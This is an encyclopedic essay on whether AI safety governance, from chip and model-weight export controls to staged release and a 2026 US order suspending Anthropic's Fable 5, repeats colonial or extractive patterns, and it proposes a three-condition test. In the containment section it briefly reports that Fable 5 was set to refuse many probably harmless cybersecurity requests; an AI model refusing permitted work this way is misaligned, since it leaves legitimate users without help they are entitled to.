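# Containment and dignity: does AI safety governance repeat colonial or extractive patterns?

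## AI safety governance and the colonial charge against it

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, to block every foreign national from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff, so the company switched both models off for all customers, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the models came back about two weeks later.

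AI safety governance is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It works through laws, export rules, company policies, testing bodies and international forums, which together make up the AI safety regime. Most of these come from a few rich countries and companies based there. Critics argue that the regime repeats habits of colonial rule, in which outsiders make the decisions and the people affected neither take part nor profit. Defenders of strict safety rules, many of them also from poorer countries, answer that an AI disaster would hit those countries hardest.

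### What the rules are meant to prevent

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The standard rises as models improve, which makes it awkward to write into law. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used a fixed threshold, covering models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. It justified the threshold by the danger that such models might help non-experts design or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or might enable powerful cyberattacks. Gupta and Reddie (2026) object in *The LLM Mirage* that computing power is a poor measure of either danger, since small specialised systems can also do military harm.

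The June order was based on officials' cybersecurity concern that someone could "jailbreak" Fable 5 (trick it past its built-in safeguards) and use it maliciously. Some researchers worry more about systems that escape human control. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader classification of risks from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment published that year. It covers malicious use, malfunction, and "systemic" risks such as the effects of AI on a whole society. One dispute is over how much of this range the actual rules cover.

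### Four layers

AI developers are the first to govern a model, because it runs on their servers before any official sees it. Leading developers write their own safety policies, which set out the abilities they treat as dangerous and the safeguards a model needs before release. They also use staged release, in which selected users get a model first and the public gets it later or gets a more restricted version. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had uncovered thousands of software vulnerabilities, and offered the model only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) put their number at about 200, including the US government. In June the public got Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with more restrictions. Supporters of staged release usually argue that it gives defenders time to repair their systems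 before attackers get the tool, but it also means that a private company decides which defenders get early access.

After Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set up AI safety institutes. These are public bodies that test frontier models, usually with access that developers grant voluntarily. Several have since replaced "safety" with "security" in their names. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, its staff, the US government, the British institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. Africa had no institute of its own when Segun and colleagues wrote, and only one African country takes part in the institutes' international network, according to *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a paper on AI policy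 in Africa.

Export controls are a state's legal power to forbid or license the transfer of goods, software or know-how to foreigners. The most important here are those of the US Department of Commerce, which restricted advanced chips in October 2022 to slow China's military modernisation. Its "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" of January 2025 went much further. It gave trusted allies easy access to chips, refused countries of concern, and set quotas for the rest. It also covered the weights of trained models, the files of numbers that hold what a model has learned. Within four months a new administration said it would scrap the framework, and in December 2025 it allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie see these reversals as a sign that the US government never settled what harm it wanted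 to prevent. The order of June 2026 then applied the same legal power to the use of a finished model. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* called this a major escalation after years of controls on chips and tools.

Containment means limiting who may build, obtain or use a frontier model, or the chips it needs, for safety or security reasons. Staged release and export controls are both forms of it.

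The outermost layer consists of international forums, which can influence what governments think and sign but don't license chips or hold back models. The G7, the G20 and the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, have each produced principles or codes for AI. China hosts a rival gathering in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping gave the keynote there in July 2026, and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). That same month the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) describes as the first universal forum on the subject with a mandate from the General Assembly. A 40-member scientific panel, co-chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa,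 supplies the Dialogue with evidence.

Ordinary domestic law also spreads to other countries. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, point to the "Brussels effect", in which European Union rules, now including the AI Act, tend to become the model for countries that had no part in writing them.

### "Global South" and "Global Majority"

The Global South means the countries of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, Asia and Oceania outside the rich industrial group. Some authors prefer "Global Majority", which Okolo and Raji define as countries in those same regions that have experienced social and economic marginalisation, and whose communities others have "racialized" into ethnic minorities. Their definition shifts the emphasis from income and geography to race and history.

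The labels "Global South" and "Global North" are both imprecise. In *At the Tensions of South and North*, Png (2022) keeps "Global South" because it helps people with a common grievance to organise, but she warns that it hides large differences between countries and leaves out poor people in rich countries.

China is the hardest country to place in a division between North and South. US chip rules target it, and developing countries negotiate at the UN as the "Group of 77 and China", a name that lists China separately from the group. Yet by Okolo and Raji's figures China holds 69.7% of AI patents against 14.2% for the United States, and its companies sell cloud services and build data centres across Africa. India is poor per head but has a large and growing AI industry. Singapore is rich and has had an AI safety institute almost since such institutes began. At the Geneva dialogue, the AI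 minister of the United Arab Emirates asked for access to technology and infrastructure to be given priority (Combs, 2026, *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*), which many African governments also want. But the Emirati company G42 is Microsoft's partner in cloud projects that Segun and colleagues list among the outside influences on African AI. A claim that holds for the Democratic Republic of the Congo may therefore be plainly false for the Emirates, so evidence about "the South" should specify the country it describes.

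### Where the critique came from

The colonial critique is older than most of the regime it now addresses. Mohamed, Png and Isaac published *Decolonial AI* in 2020, two years before the American chip rules and three before the Bletchley Park summit. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory in London. They adopted the term "coloniality", which means the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, and described technology corporations as "metropoles" with the rest of society at their periphery. They discussed safety briefly, in criticising the Asilomar principles of 2017, an early set of guidelines for AI. They faulted the principles for concentrating on autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people across most tasks) without recognising that threats to peace and security reach conflict zones in developing countries first.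 They called both subjects critical, but objected to which people the drafters had in mind.

Png then applied the argument to governance itself. "Inclusive AI governance" had become a popular phrase by 2022, but she doubted that inviting more participants would change much. She drew on what other scholars call the "paradox of participation", in which an institution can include representatives from poor countries without changing who has the power to set the agenda and distribute resources.

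By July 2026, campaigners at the UN were also using this language. Three days before the Geneva dialogue, the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), made with the Global South Alliance, accused the AI industry of consolidating "neocolonial structures of development" and blamed both American and Chinese corporations. Governments tend to use milder language. According to EJIL: Talk!, the Group of 77 and China's statement in Geneva did not mention dignity, freedom or human rights.

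### The charge in five claims

"Colonial" bundles several complaints. They need different kinds of evidence, and a critic can be right about one and wrong about the next.

1. The regime keeps other countries from the technology. Gupta and Reddie write that safety through scarcity amounts, for the Global South, to "enforced technological underdevelopment": if rules tie permission to computing power, local developers face a barrier and must rent what they need from firms in the North.

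2. Countries that must live with the rules have no say in them. This complaint has official backing. A UN press release, EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), concedes that the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say in designing its governance. In September 2026 the Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries cannot merely receive norms that they did little to shape, as reported in The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

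3. Rule-makers do not count the harms that fall on people elsewhere. Safety testing concentrates on model risk, the danger from what a model can do, such as helping with a cyberattack. Critics say that it neglects deployment risk, the danger from how someone uses a system in a particular place. Gupta and Reddie give the examples of automated over-policing and of biometric systems that shut people out.

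4. Companies take labour and data from poorer countries and keep most of the gain. Ahmed, in *The white saviour industrial complex and global AI governance*, describes a division of work in which the stable, well-paid AI jobs stay in the West and the precarious ones go abroad. The South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, adds a complaint about data in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026): countries risk depending on foreign AI systems that learned from those countries' own national data.

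5. The regime denies the equal standing of the people it governs. Ahmed compares Western AI governance to the "white saviour" of development aid, who arrives with a ready-made remedy and overlooks what local people know and can do. A country could have chips, a vote and decent wages and still have this grievance, if others treated it as a ward.

One of these claims can be true in a case where another is not. The June order barred a British bank as well as a Kenyan university, so it is evidence about access and unilateral decisions, but hardly about a divide between North and South. A government can take part in every forum while its citizens label data for low pay, which is another form of Png's paradox. The joint statement of July 2026 is mainly about the AI industry's data centres, workforce, and demand for minerals and water, much of which would exist without safety rules. Evidence counts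 against safety governance in particular only if it shows that the rules cause the wrong, depend on it, or shield it from criticism.

### The safety advocates' answer

Safety advocates reply that poor countries have the most to lose from weak safety rules. If a model helps someone start an epidemic or take down a banking system, the damage will spread beyond the country that built the model, and states with weak health services and few security engineers will recover last. Nobody asked those states whether they accept the danger, so on this view a company that races ahead imposes more on the world than a government that restrains it.

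Several African authors make a version of this case without regarding it as foreign. Segun and colleagues, two dozen researchers and practitioners, argue that AI's risks to African communities are no less urgent than elsewhere and may be more severe. They want an African AI safety institute, a yearly forum under the African Union, and tests in more than 25 African languages. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* likewise urges African governments to take up AI safety in their own interest, not as a concession to outsiders. Yet both papers criticize Africa's absence from the design of the regime, and Segun and colleagues list "data-colonial dependency" among the continent's risks. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether Africans need more safety governance, among people who agree that the current regime excludes them.

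It is harder to say how well this answer represents the views of the governments concerned. Bąk, Sarin and Mak, writing from Asia in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (2026), say that policymakers there are so busy keeping pace with foreign technology that they have barely begun to discuss catastrophic risk. The South Centre calls AI "first and foremost" a development issue for the Global South. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that in the written submissions before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. That count covers governments from every region, so it can't show what the poorer ones alone would choose.

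## What makes a form of rule colonial or extractive

Scholars disputed the meaning of "colonialism" long before anyone applied it to AI. Narrowly, it means foreign rule over a territory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Colonialism* describes it as a practice of domination in which one people subjugates another. The word comes from the Latin *colonus*, a farmer, because colonising powers usually sent settlers. "Imperialism" comes from *imperium*, command, and usually means control without much settlement, as when the United States ruled the Philippines.

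The University of Zurich's *Definition of Colonialism* quotes the historian Jürgen Osterhammel, who describes colonialism as a relationship in which a minority of foreign invaders makes the fundamental decisions about the lives of a majority, in pursuit of interests that often originate in a distant capital. The rulers reject cultural compromise and are "convinced of their own superiority and of their ordained mandate to rule". The Zurich page adds that a people's dependence on others isn't colonialism unless they lose a significant part of their political sovereignty. A glossary from Tufts University uses a broader definition that counts economic dependence among the forms of colonial dominance. A country that runs its ministries on a foreign company's AI might be colonised under the Tufts definition, but is not under the Zurich one.

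Colonial rulers usually also gave a reason why the people they ruled should not govern themselves. Pope Innocent IV accepted that non-believers had rightful authority over themselves and their property, but held that they lost it if they proved unable to live by principles that any reasonable person would recognise. Spanish colonists later cited nakedness, unwillingness to work and alleged cannibalism as proof that Indigenous Americans could not live by such principles. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill, a liberal who worked for the British East India Company, thought that people became capable of self-government only at a certain stage of civilisation, and that until then a more advanced nation could rule them despotically for their own improvement.

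The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960) condemned "alien subjugation, domination and exploitation". It also ruled out inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness as a pretext for delaying independence, directly contradicting Mill. According to the UN yearbook's chapter on the declaration, 43 African and Asian countries sponsored the text. It passed by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions.

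### Control that outlasts the flag

In *Neo-Colonialism, the Last Stage of Imperialism*, Ghana's first president, Kwame Nkrumah (1965), argued that independence had not ended outside control. A neo-colonial state has the trappings of sovereignty, but outsiders direct its economy and, through the economy, its policy. Nkrumah wrote that the stronger power may control the banking system, pay part of the cost of running the government, place its own officials where they can dictate policy, or oblige the country to take its manufactures and shut out competing ones. He thought this control could be exercised by a state other than the former ruler, or by a "consortium of financial interests", as in the Congo, so the concept extends fairly easily to private companies.

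Nkrumah considered neo-colonialism worse than colonial rule in one respect, because an imperial government at least had to justify its actions abroad to its own public, whereas neo-colonialism gave "power without responsibility". He accepted that a nominally independent government keeps some room for manoeuvre, including "the ability to change masters". That phrase also fits a government choosing between American and Chinese AI suppliers.

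"Coloniality" is broader still. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, in *Coloniality of Power, Eurocentrism, and Latin America* (2000), argued that the conquest of the Americas produced a ranking of people by race, and that the colonisers assigned work accordingly: wages for whites, serfdom for Indians, slavery for Africans. The ranking survived the empires and still affects who holds authority, whose labour is cheap and whose knowledge counts. Coloniality has no end date comparable to the departure of a colonial administration, which makes the concept useful for explaining long-lasting inequality but hard to disprove in any particular case.

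### What "extractive" adds

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson popularised the term "extractive institutions" in *Why Nations Fail* (2012). They meant institutions that take income and wealth from one part of society to benefit another, usually with the support of a political system that concentrates power in a few hands. One of their colonial examples is the forced labour draft that supplied the Spanish silver mines at Potosí. They also apply the term to rule by a country's own government, as in the Soviet Union and in Sierra Leone after independence, where the state kept the marketing boards that the British had set up and went on underpaying farmers for their crops.

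Their unit of analysis is a single society, but most complaints about AI involve relations across borders. In those cases, a relation is extractive if it takes labour, data or resources from one group mainly for another's gain, on terms the first group could not realistically refuse. The condition about refusal is needed because almost every trade takes something from somebody.

In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias combine the ideas of colonialism and extraction. They argue that older empires appropriated land, bodies and minerals, and that companies now appropriate human life by turning it into data they can profit from. They call this "data colonialism" and insist that they mean the term literally. They concede that social media platforms have no equivalent to the violence of conquest, but think data colonialism has the same function as the older kind, which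 is to seize resources on a scale that makes a new economic order possible. They count people in rich countries among the colonised too.

Later authors often return to a divide between the Global North and South. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) describes institutions, mostly in the North, that take language data from communities in the South, build models with it and sell the resulting tools back to the same communities. This version is easier to test than Couldry and Mejias's because an investigator could find out who supplied the data, whether they could have declined, and who was paid.

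### Dispossession through standards

*Decolonial AI*, a 2020 paper by Mohamed and colleagues, applies this vocabulary to AI in detail and divides the technology's colonial features into three categories. "Algorithmic oppression" covers automated systems that prolong one group's subordination to another, such as predictive policing trained on discriminatory records. "Algorithmic exploitation" covers ways the industry takes unfair advantage of people, often already marginalised ones. It includes low-paid data labelling and the testing of unfinished systems on people with weak legal protection. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tested its tools on the 2015 Nigerian and 2017 Kenyan elections, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain.

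The category most relevant to safety governance is "algorithmic dispossession", in which regulatory policies concentrate power, assets or rights in a minority and deprive the majority of them. Mohamed and colleagues describe how a governance standard might do this. Rich states and companies write the norms early, and partner countries adopt and enforce them, often by copying guidelines made for other conditions. By the time poorer countries are ready to write their own rules, the early movers have gained commercial advantages and the alternatives are no longer discussed. Their main example is the OECD's AI principles.

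They explain the mechanism better than they support it with evidence. They cite a review of AI ethics guidelines that found Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia underrepresented, and they rely heavily on one development commission's report for the claim that copied rules do harm. They also point to the 2019 G20 summit, where India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on data flows, because they did not see their priorities in it. This supports the complaint about drafting, but it also shows that three developing countries could reject a text they disliked, which a dispossessed country couldn't do. Proving dispossession would also require showing that the standard binds the countries that refused it, perhaps because their exporters or banks must comply anyway.

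Png offers a historical reason to expect such a step. She draws on legal scholars, among them Antony Anghie, who argue that core concepts of international law took shape during colonial rule and still carry its assumptions. If so, a new AI treaty could inherit a bias that none of its drafters intended. Colonial origins don't make this outcome certain, though, since African and Asian governments used international institutions to obtain the independence declaration of 1960.

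*Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) applies these categories to speech-to-text software. It argues that favouring colonial languages in such software can extend an old instrument of colonial government into digital infrastructure.

### A test in three conditions

These definitions have enough in common to yield a test. None of their authors proposed it. It is a working tool for judging AI safety rules, with parts taken from several of them. A rule or arrangement shows a *colonial pattern* if it meets three conditions:

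1. **No say.** Those it binds take no part in making it, and could not refuse or change it at a cost they could bear.
2. **One-way value.** The gains go mainly to those who make the rule, without a comparable return to those it binds.
3. **Unfitness.** The rule-makers justify the arrangement by claiming that those it binds are not competent to decide for themselves.

Osterhammel's definition comes closest to containing all of them. Nkrumah's account shows how the conditions can hold without a governor or a garrison.

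The phrase "no say" doesn't specify whose say counts. Ypi, in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), holds that colonialism is wrong because it creates a political association that denies its members "equal and reciprocal terms of cooperation". Han van Wietmarschen, in *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism* (2018), recounts Laura Valentini's objection that this is ambiguous, since it could mean that the colonisers wrong each colonised person or that they wrong the group as a single agent. In practice, the sensible test is whether those bound by a rule had a part in it. If the rule binds states, the question is whether the states had a part, but if it binds workers or users, representation by their foreign minister is not enough.

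"One-way value" has to include security as well as money, data and labour. If an American rule makes an epidemic in Lagos less likely, Nigerians gain from it, so the rule doesn't meet this condition even if no Nigerian helped write it. Whether a safety rule meets the condition therefore depends partly on how dangerous frontier models are, which is disputed. Colonial administrators also claimed to bring security and improvement, so rule-makers have to demonstrate the benefit rather than rely on their own confidence in it.

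Judging people unfit is different from ordinary caution. A supplier might refuse to send a powerful model's files to a laboratory that has no guarded server room. Anyone can check that reason, and the laboratory can build the room. But if the supplier treats a whole country as incapable of handling the technology, and only the supplier can make or revise that judgement, it is declaring the country unfit. According to *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a study of colonial content on online platforms, the colonial worldview placed colonisers closer to full humanity and the colonised nearer to barbarism. People who held this view could then present conquest as a gift of medicine and development.

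These conditions distinguish a colonial pattern from inequality, market dependence and foreign investment, which can resemble it. Norway has far more computing power per person than Malawi. This inequality may have colonial causes, but it does not mean that Norway makes rules for Malawi. A country that buys all its cloud services from abroad depends on a market, but it can still have a say as long as it can change supplier or build its own. Nkrumah, who wrote that "the question is one of power," welcomed foreign capital if it followed the country's own national plan.

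Exclusion is harder to classify. A group of states that keeps a technology to itself gives outsiders no say but takes nothing from them. The case changes if the excluded countries must then rent the technology at whatever price the group sets, because the restriction earns income for the states that imposed it. Great-power dominance usually fails the unfitness condition. When the United States withholds advanced chips from China for fear of China's military, the Chinese government may well resent it, but the United States is treating China as a capable rival, and its stated reason is close to the opposite of Mill's.

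### Where the test is too strict

The test would miss many cases of colonialism. Ritwik Agrawal and Allen Buchanan argued in 2025 that the fundamental wrong of colonialism was the "non-autonomy assumption", the belief that colonised people were not competent adults. Weltman (2026), in *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, answers with three terrible cases that he thinks began without it. King James I's charter for Virginia reserved a fifth of the gold and silver for the crown and called the inhabitants "Infidels and Savages", but it also provided for a coinage to trade with them, which treated them as rational people. France invaded Algeria on the pretext that its ruler had struck the French consul, but the blow would hardly have been an insult if the French had thought of the ruler as a child. Japan took Korea largely for strategic reasons, and its colonial government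 quarrelled with Japanese settlers who wanted it to treat Koreans as uncivilised.

The Virginia case is the weakest of these, since a charter that promises to rescue people from "miserable Ignorance" comes close to calling them unfit. Algeria is a strong case, and Alexis de Tocqueville's support for the colony is further evidence for the same conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he favoured it for French prestige and as an outlet for surplus population, while admitting that it probably did not bring the Algerians good government.

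Defenders of AI safety rules seldom say that anyone is unfit. They usually appeal to the danger to third parties, but a similar appeal to the common good ended up justifying colonial conquest. The sixteenth-century Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria denied that the Pope could give away the Americas or that Christians could conquer the Indians to punish their sins. Yet he allowed force when Indian communities broke the Law of Nations, for instance by obstructing peaceful travel and trade, because such breaches affected people who had not consented to them. Ypi quotes his conclusion that the Spaniards could import goods the locals lacked and export their gold and silver.

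People can reasonably object to a neighbour's leaking reactor, so Vitoria's example does not discredit every appeal to common danger. But it suggests asking who judges whether the danger is real and what would reduce it. If the rule-makers keep that judgement to themselves because they think the others can't be trusted with it, they are again claiming that the others are unfit, though less openly.

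For these reasons, it is more useful to report which conditions a form of rule meets than to give it a pass or fail. If a form of rule gives people no say and takes their wealth, but its rulers never call them incompetent, it does not meet all the conditions, yet it is still an outrage. Each condition also calls for a different remedy: a vote, a share of the gains, or an end to treating people as wards.

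### Three invented cases

Suppose that a rich ally of the United States has built its hospital software on an American model, and the US government cuts off access overnight without consulting it. The United States takes nothing from the ally, and an American company loses a customer. If the stated reason is that any foreigner might leak the model, the order doesn't imply that the ally is incompetent either. Still, it shows how exposed the ally is to another state's decisions, and the ally has good reason to complain. Ypi counts "seriously unequal alliances" among the close relatives of colonialism, and that seems the right category for this case. British customers were in roughly this position in June 2026.

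A poor country's health ministry might compare several foreign diagnostic systems and buy one that its developers have tested only on patients elsewhere. If the system performs badly, the ministry has made a bad purchase. The seller may have been negligent and patients may be hurt, but this isn't a colonial pattern, because the ministry chose freely, nobody called it incompetent, and it got something for its money, if less than it hoped. That conclusion depends heavily on the ministry's freedom to choose. If a lender had made this product a condition of a loan and forbidden its rivals, the country would be close to Nkrumah's state that is "obliged" to take the imperial power's goods. An investigator would therefore need to see the loan agreement as well as the contract of sale.

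In the guardian case, the most awkward one, a foreign committee decides which AI systems a country may use. Its members are honest and well informed, charge no fee, collect no data, and believe that the country's own officials would choose badly. This fully meets the no-say and unfitness conditions, but the committee gains no value, so by the strict test there is no colonial pattern. Ypi would reject that result. She argues that "even benign colonialism" is wrong because it denies equal terms, and the committee does this however kind it is. Agrawal and Buchanan would also find here the wrong they consider fundamental. Other philosophers think colonialism is wrong only because of what typically comes with it, and would object less to a harmless guardian.

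Dropping the one-way-value condition would let the definition cover this case, but "colonial" would then no longer distinguish a plunderer from an overbearing doctor, and public critics of AI governance usually call it both colonial and extractive. "Paternalism" accurately describes what the committee does, and it can be a serious wrong to people's dignity, meaning their equal standing. There is also reason to doubt that such a guardian would stay harmless. Mill argued that foreigners govern badly because they don't know local conditions, don't sympathise with the people they rule, favour their own kind in disputes, and go abroad to get rich. He proposed a corps of trained, salaried administrators to avoid these problems, but he could not explain what would keep them honest when the people they governed could not hold them to account.

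### The quarrel over the word

Some of the sharpest criticism of this vocabulary comes from scholars who take colonialism seriously. In *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor* (2012), Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argue that decolonisation means giving land and life back to Indigenous peoples. They say that talk of decolonising schools or methods lets settlers feel absolved while keeping the land. Similarly, an AI company could easily announce that it had decolonised a dataset while keeping every decision about the model to itself.

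Mohamed and colleagues anticipate this objection by distinguishing territorial decolonisation from "structural" decolonisation, which tries to undo colonial habits in economics, language and thought. They say they are concerned only with the structural kind. Tuck and Yang would probably not be satisfied, since they object to extending the word in this way. But their objection has less force against calling a rule colonial than against calling its repair decolonisation. A critic can find a colonial pattern in an export rule and ask for a veto or a share of the profits without claiming that either would return anyone's land. Png also worries about false remedies. She borrows the Bolivian sociologist Silvia Rivera Cusicanqui's term *gatopardismo* to describe people who call for revolutionary change but in practice alter existing power structures only on the surface.

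The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, who teaches at Cornell, makes a different complaint in *Against Decolonisation* (2022). He accepts decolonisation in the sense of a colony becoming self-governing, but objects to the demand that Africans give up every idea, language or institution with a trace of the colonial past. He argues that this demand treats Africans as passive and ignores those who adopted modern ideas such as representative government because they judged them good, and then changed them to suit themselves. He criticises the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, among others. Mohamed and colleagues use Ngũgĩ's campaign against the dominance of English to illustrate one view of decolonisation.

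Táíwò's argument applies to AI safety too. Two dozen African researchers have asked for an African AI safety institute, and anyone who dismisses AI safety as a Western imposition has to discount their judgement. But his argument doesn't clear the regime as a whole, because people can exercise judgement and still have only poor options that others have set. Png also rejects the picture of a passive South, and cites research on global norms that came from developing countries. Táíwò's criticism does rule out inferring a colonial pattern from an idea's foreign origin. Under the no-say condition, the evidence has to concern what Africans could decide and what they did decide.

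A more general complaint is that calling a practice colonial condemns it before anyone has considered the evidence, because almost everyone agrees that colonialism was wrong. Stretching the term makes this worse. *From Distorted Mirrors to Sovereign Reflections* (2026) describes personal data as something companies have "stolen or coerced from us" and processed in a "metropole" of cloud servers in Silicon Valley or Beijing. "Us" here means more or less anyone with an online account. If a lawyer in Oslo is colonised in the same sense as a farmer whose government cannot refuse a foreign rule, the word no longer identifies the farmer's particular problem.

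Defenders of the vocabulary can accept much of this. Mohamed and colleagues warn that dividing the world into metropole and periphery can reduce real lives to crude opposites such as "West and the rest". But a narrow enough definition could exclude any modern institution. *Colonialism versus Imperialism* quotes the political theorist Daniel Butt's advice that "overly stipulative definitions should be resisted", because colonised peoples' experiences varied so much. The three conditions are open to that criticism too, which is another reason to report on them separately.

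The better argument for keeping the word "colonial" is that it prompts people to look for facts they would otherwise miss. "Inequality" describes a gap but not how it arose. Colonial rulers used subject populations as testing grounds, and with that history in mind, Mohamed and colleagues ask why Cambridge Analytica's conduct in Nigeria and Kenya drew international attention only after the company had begun to affect elections in the West.

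## Containment: who is kept from frontier AI, and by what means

Containment takes three forms, and the charge of colonialism fits some of them better than others. A developer may withhold or weaken a model for everyone. A company or government may choose who gets a finished model. A government may limit exports of the chips and model weights that other countries would need to build or run models themselves.

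Critics who see colonial patterns in AI safety governance have their weakest case against restraints on developers. Anthropic set Fable 5's safeguards to refuse many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A programmer in Ohio ran into the same refusals as one in Lagos. A complete pause on frontier development would likewise affect companies in rich countries first. People in poor countries might still lose something useful, and nobody would have consulted them, but people in rich countries would go without it too.

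Selective release and export limits are different because they separate people who may have the technology from people who may not. The US government and Anthropic moved that line several times between January 2025 and July 2026.

### Rationing chips and weights by country

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, and sorted countries into three tiers to decide who would get one. The table draws on the rule's text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) and on a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

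| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of the most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom | No national cap | Allowed in secure facilities |
| 2 | Everyone else, including India, Brazil, Nigeria, Singapore, Poland and Switzerland | Presumption of approval up to a national cap, then refusal | Presumption of denial for companies based there |
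| 3 | Macau and 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti, Somalia and Sudan | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of capped countries at about 120. That looks too low, since subtracting the other two tiers from the UN's 193 members leaves more than 150.

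The rule measured chips in "total processing performance" (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Each Tier 2 country could receive 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put this at up to 50,000 advanced GPUs, the processors that most AI developers use. A buyer outside Tier 3 could also get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or roughly 1,700 of the same chips, without needing a licence or counting toward the national cap.

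The cap was the same for every Tier 2 country, whatever its size. It allowed one chip for about every 29,000 people in India and one for about every 14 in Luxembourg. A government could double its allowance to 100,000 chips by signing an agreement that aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy.

*Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from BIS, the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, explains that chips belonging to companies that passed a security review did not count against the host country's cap. A vetted company from a Tier 2 country could buy up to 320,000 GPUs over two years. A vetted company from Tier 1 had no overall limit, and could place up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country, which for a large firm probably meant hundreds of thousands of chips. It could place no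 more than 25% in all Tier 2 countries combined, and an American company had to keep at least half in the United States. A country like Kenya could therefore have hosted a great deal of computing power, as long as an American cloud company owned it.

The rule on model weights was harsher. It covered closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, roughly double the number used for the largest models at the time. An American company could keep such weights in a Mumbai data centre that met the security standards, but an Indian company with an equally secure building there would face a presumption of denial when it applied. The rule also applied to models that foreigners trained outside the United States on American-controlled chips, so a developer in São Paulo could have needed US permission to export its own model.

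This part of the Framework comes closest to the third condition for a colonial pattern, that rule-makers treat others as unfit to decide. A Tier 2 company could earn trust with chips by building the guarded server room, but doing so made little difference for weights, because the location of its headquarters mattered more. A less insulting explanation is that American courts can punish an American company much more easily than an Indian one. But if the rule is based on legal reach, nothing a careful Indian company does will be enough to satisfy it.

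Wealth doesn't explain the tiers very well. No country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia was in Tier 1, but neither were Switzerland, Israel, Singapore or 17 of the European Union's 27 members. Poland and Brazil were both outside Tier 1, and their officials could have made almost the same objections to the Framework. The White House said it chose countries that had strong protection for technology and shared America's interests.

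Tier 3 consisted of Macau and "Country Group D:5", the Commerce Department's list of countries under an American arms embargo. The Congo and Haiti were on that list because of armed conflict and weapons, and the Framework applied it to AI chips. The exemption for small orders did not cover Tier 3. A university in Kampala could have bought a thousand advanced GPUs without a licence, while one in Kinshasa that wanted ten for a data centre would have faced a presumption of denial. Ten chips in a university would be of little use to a militia, though some caution about diversion to armed groups is reasonable.

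The caps never took effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the new administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule and would not enforce it, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025). The Framework is therefore good evidence of how American officials thought about the rest of the world, but not evidence that the caps held back any country's development. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticised the rule as "sweeping" and "interventionist" because it dictated how many chips buyers could have, where they could put them and how they had to secure them.

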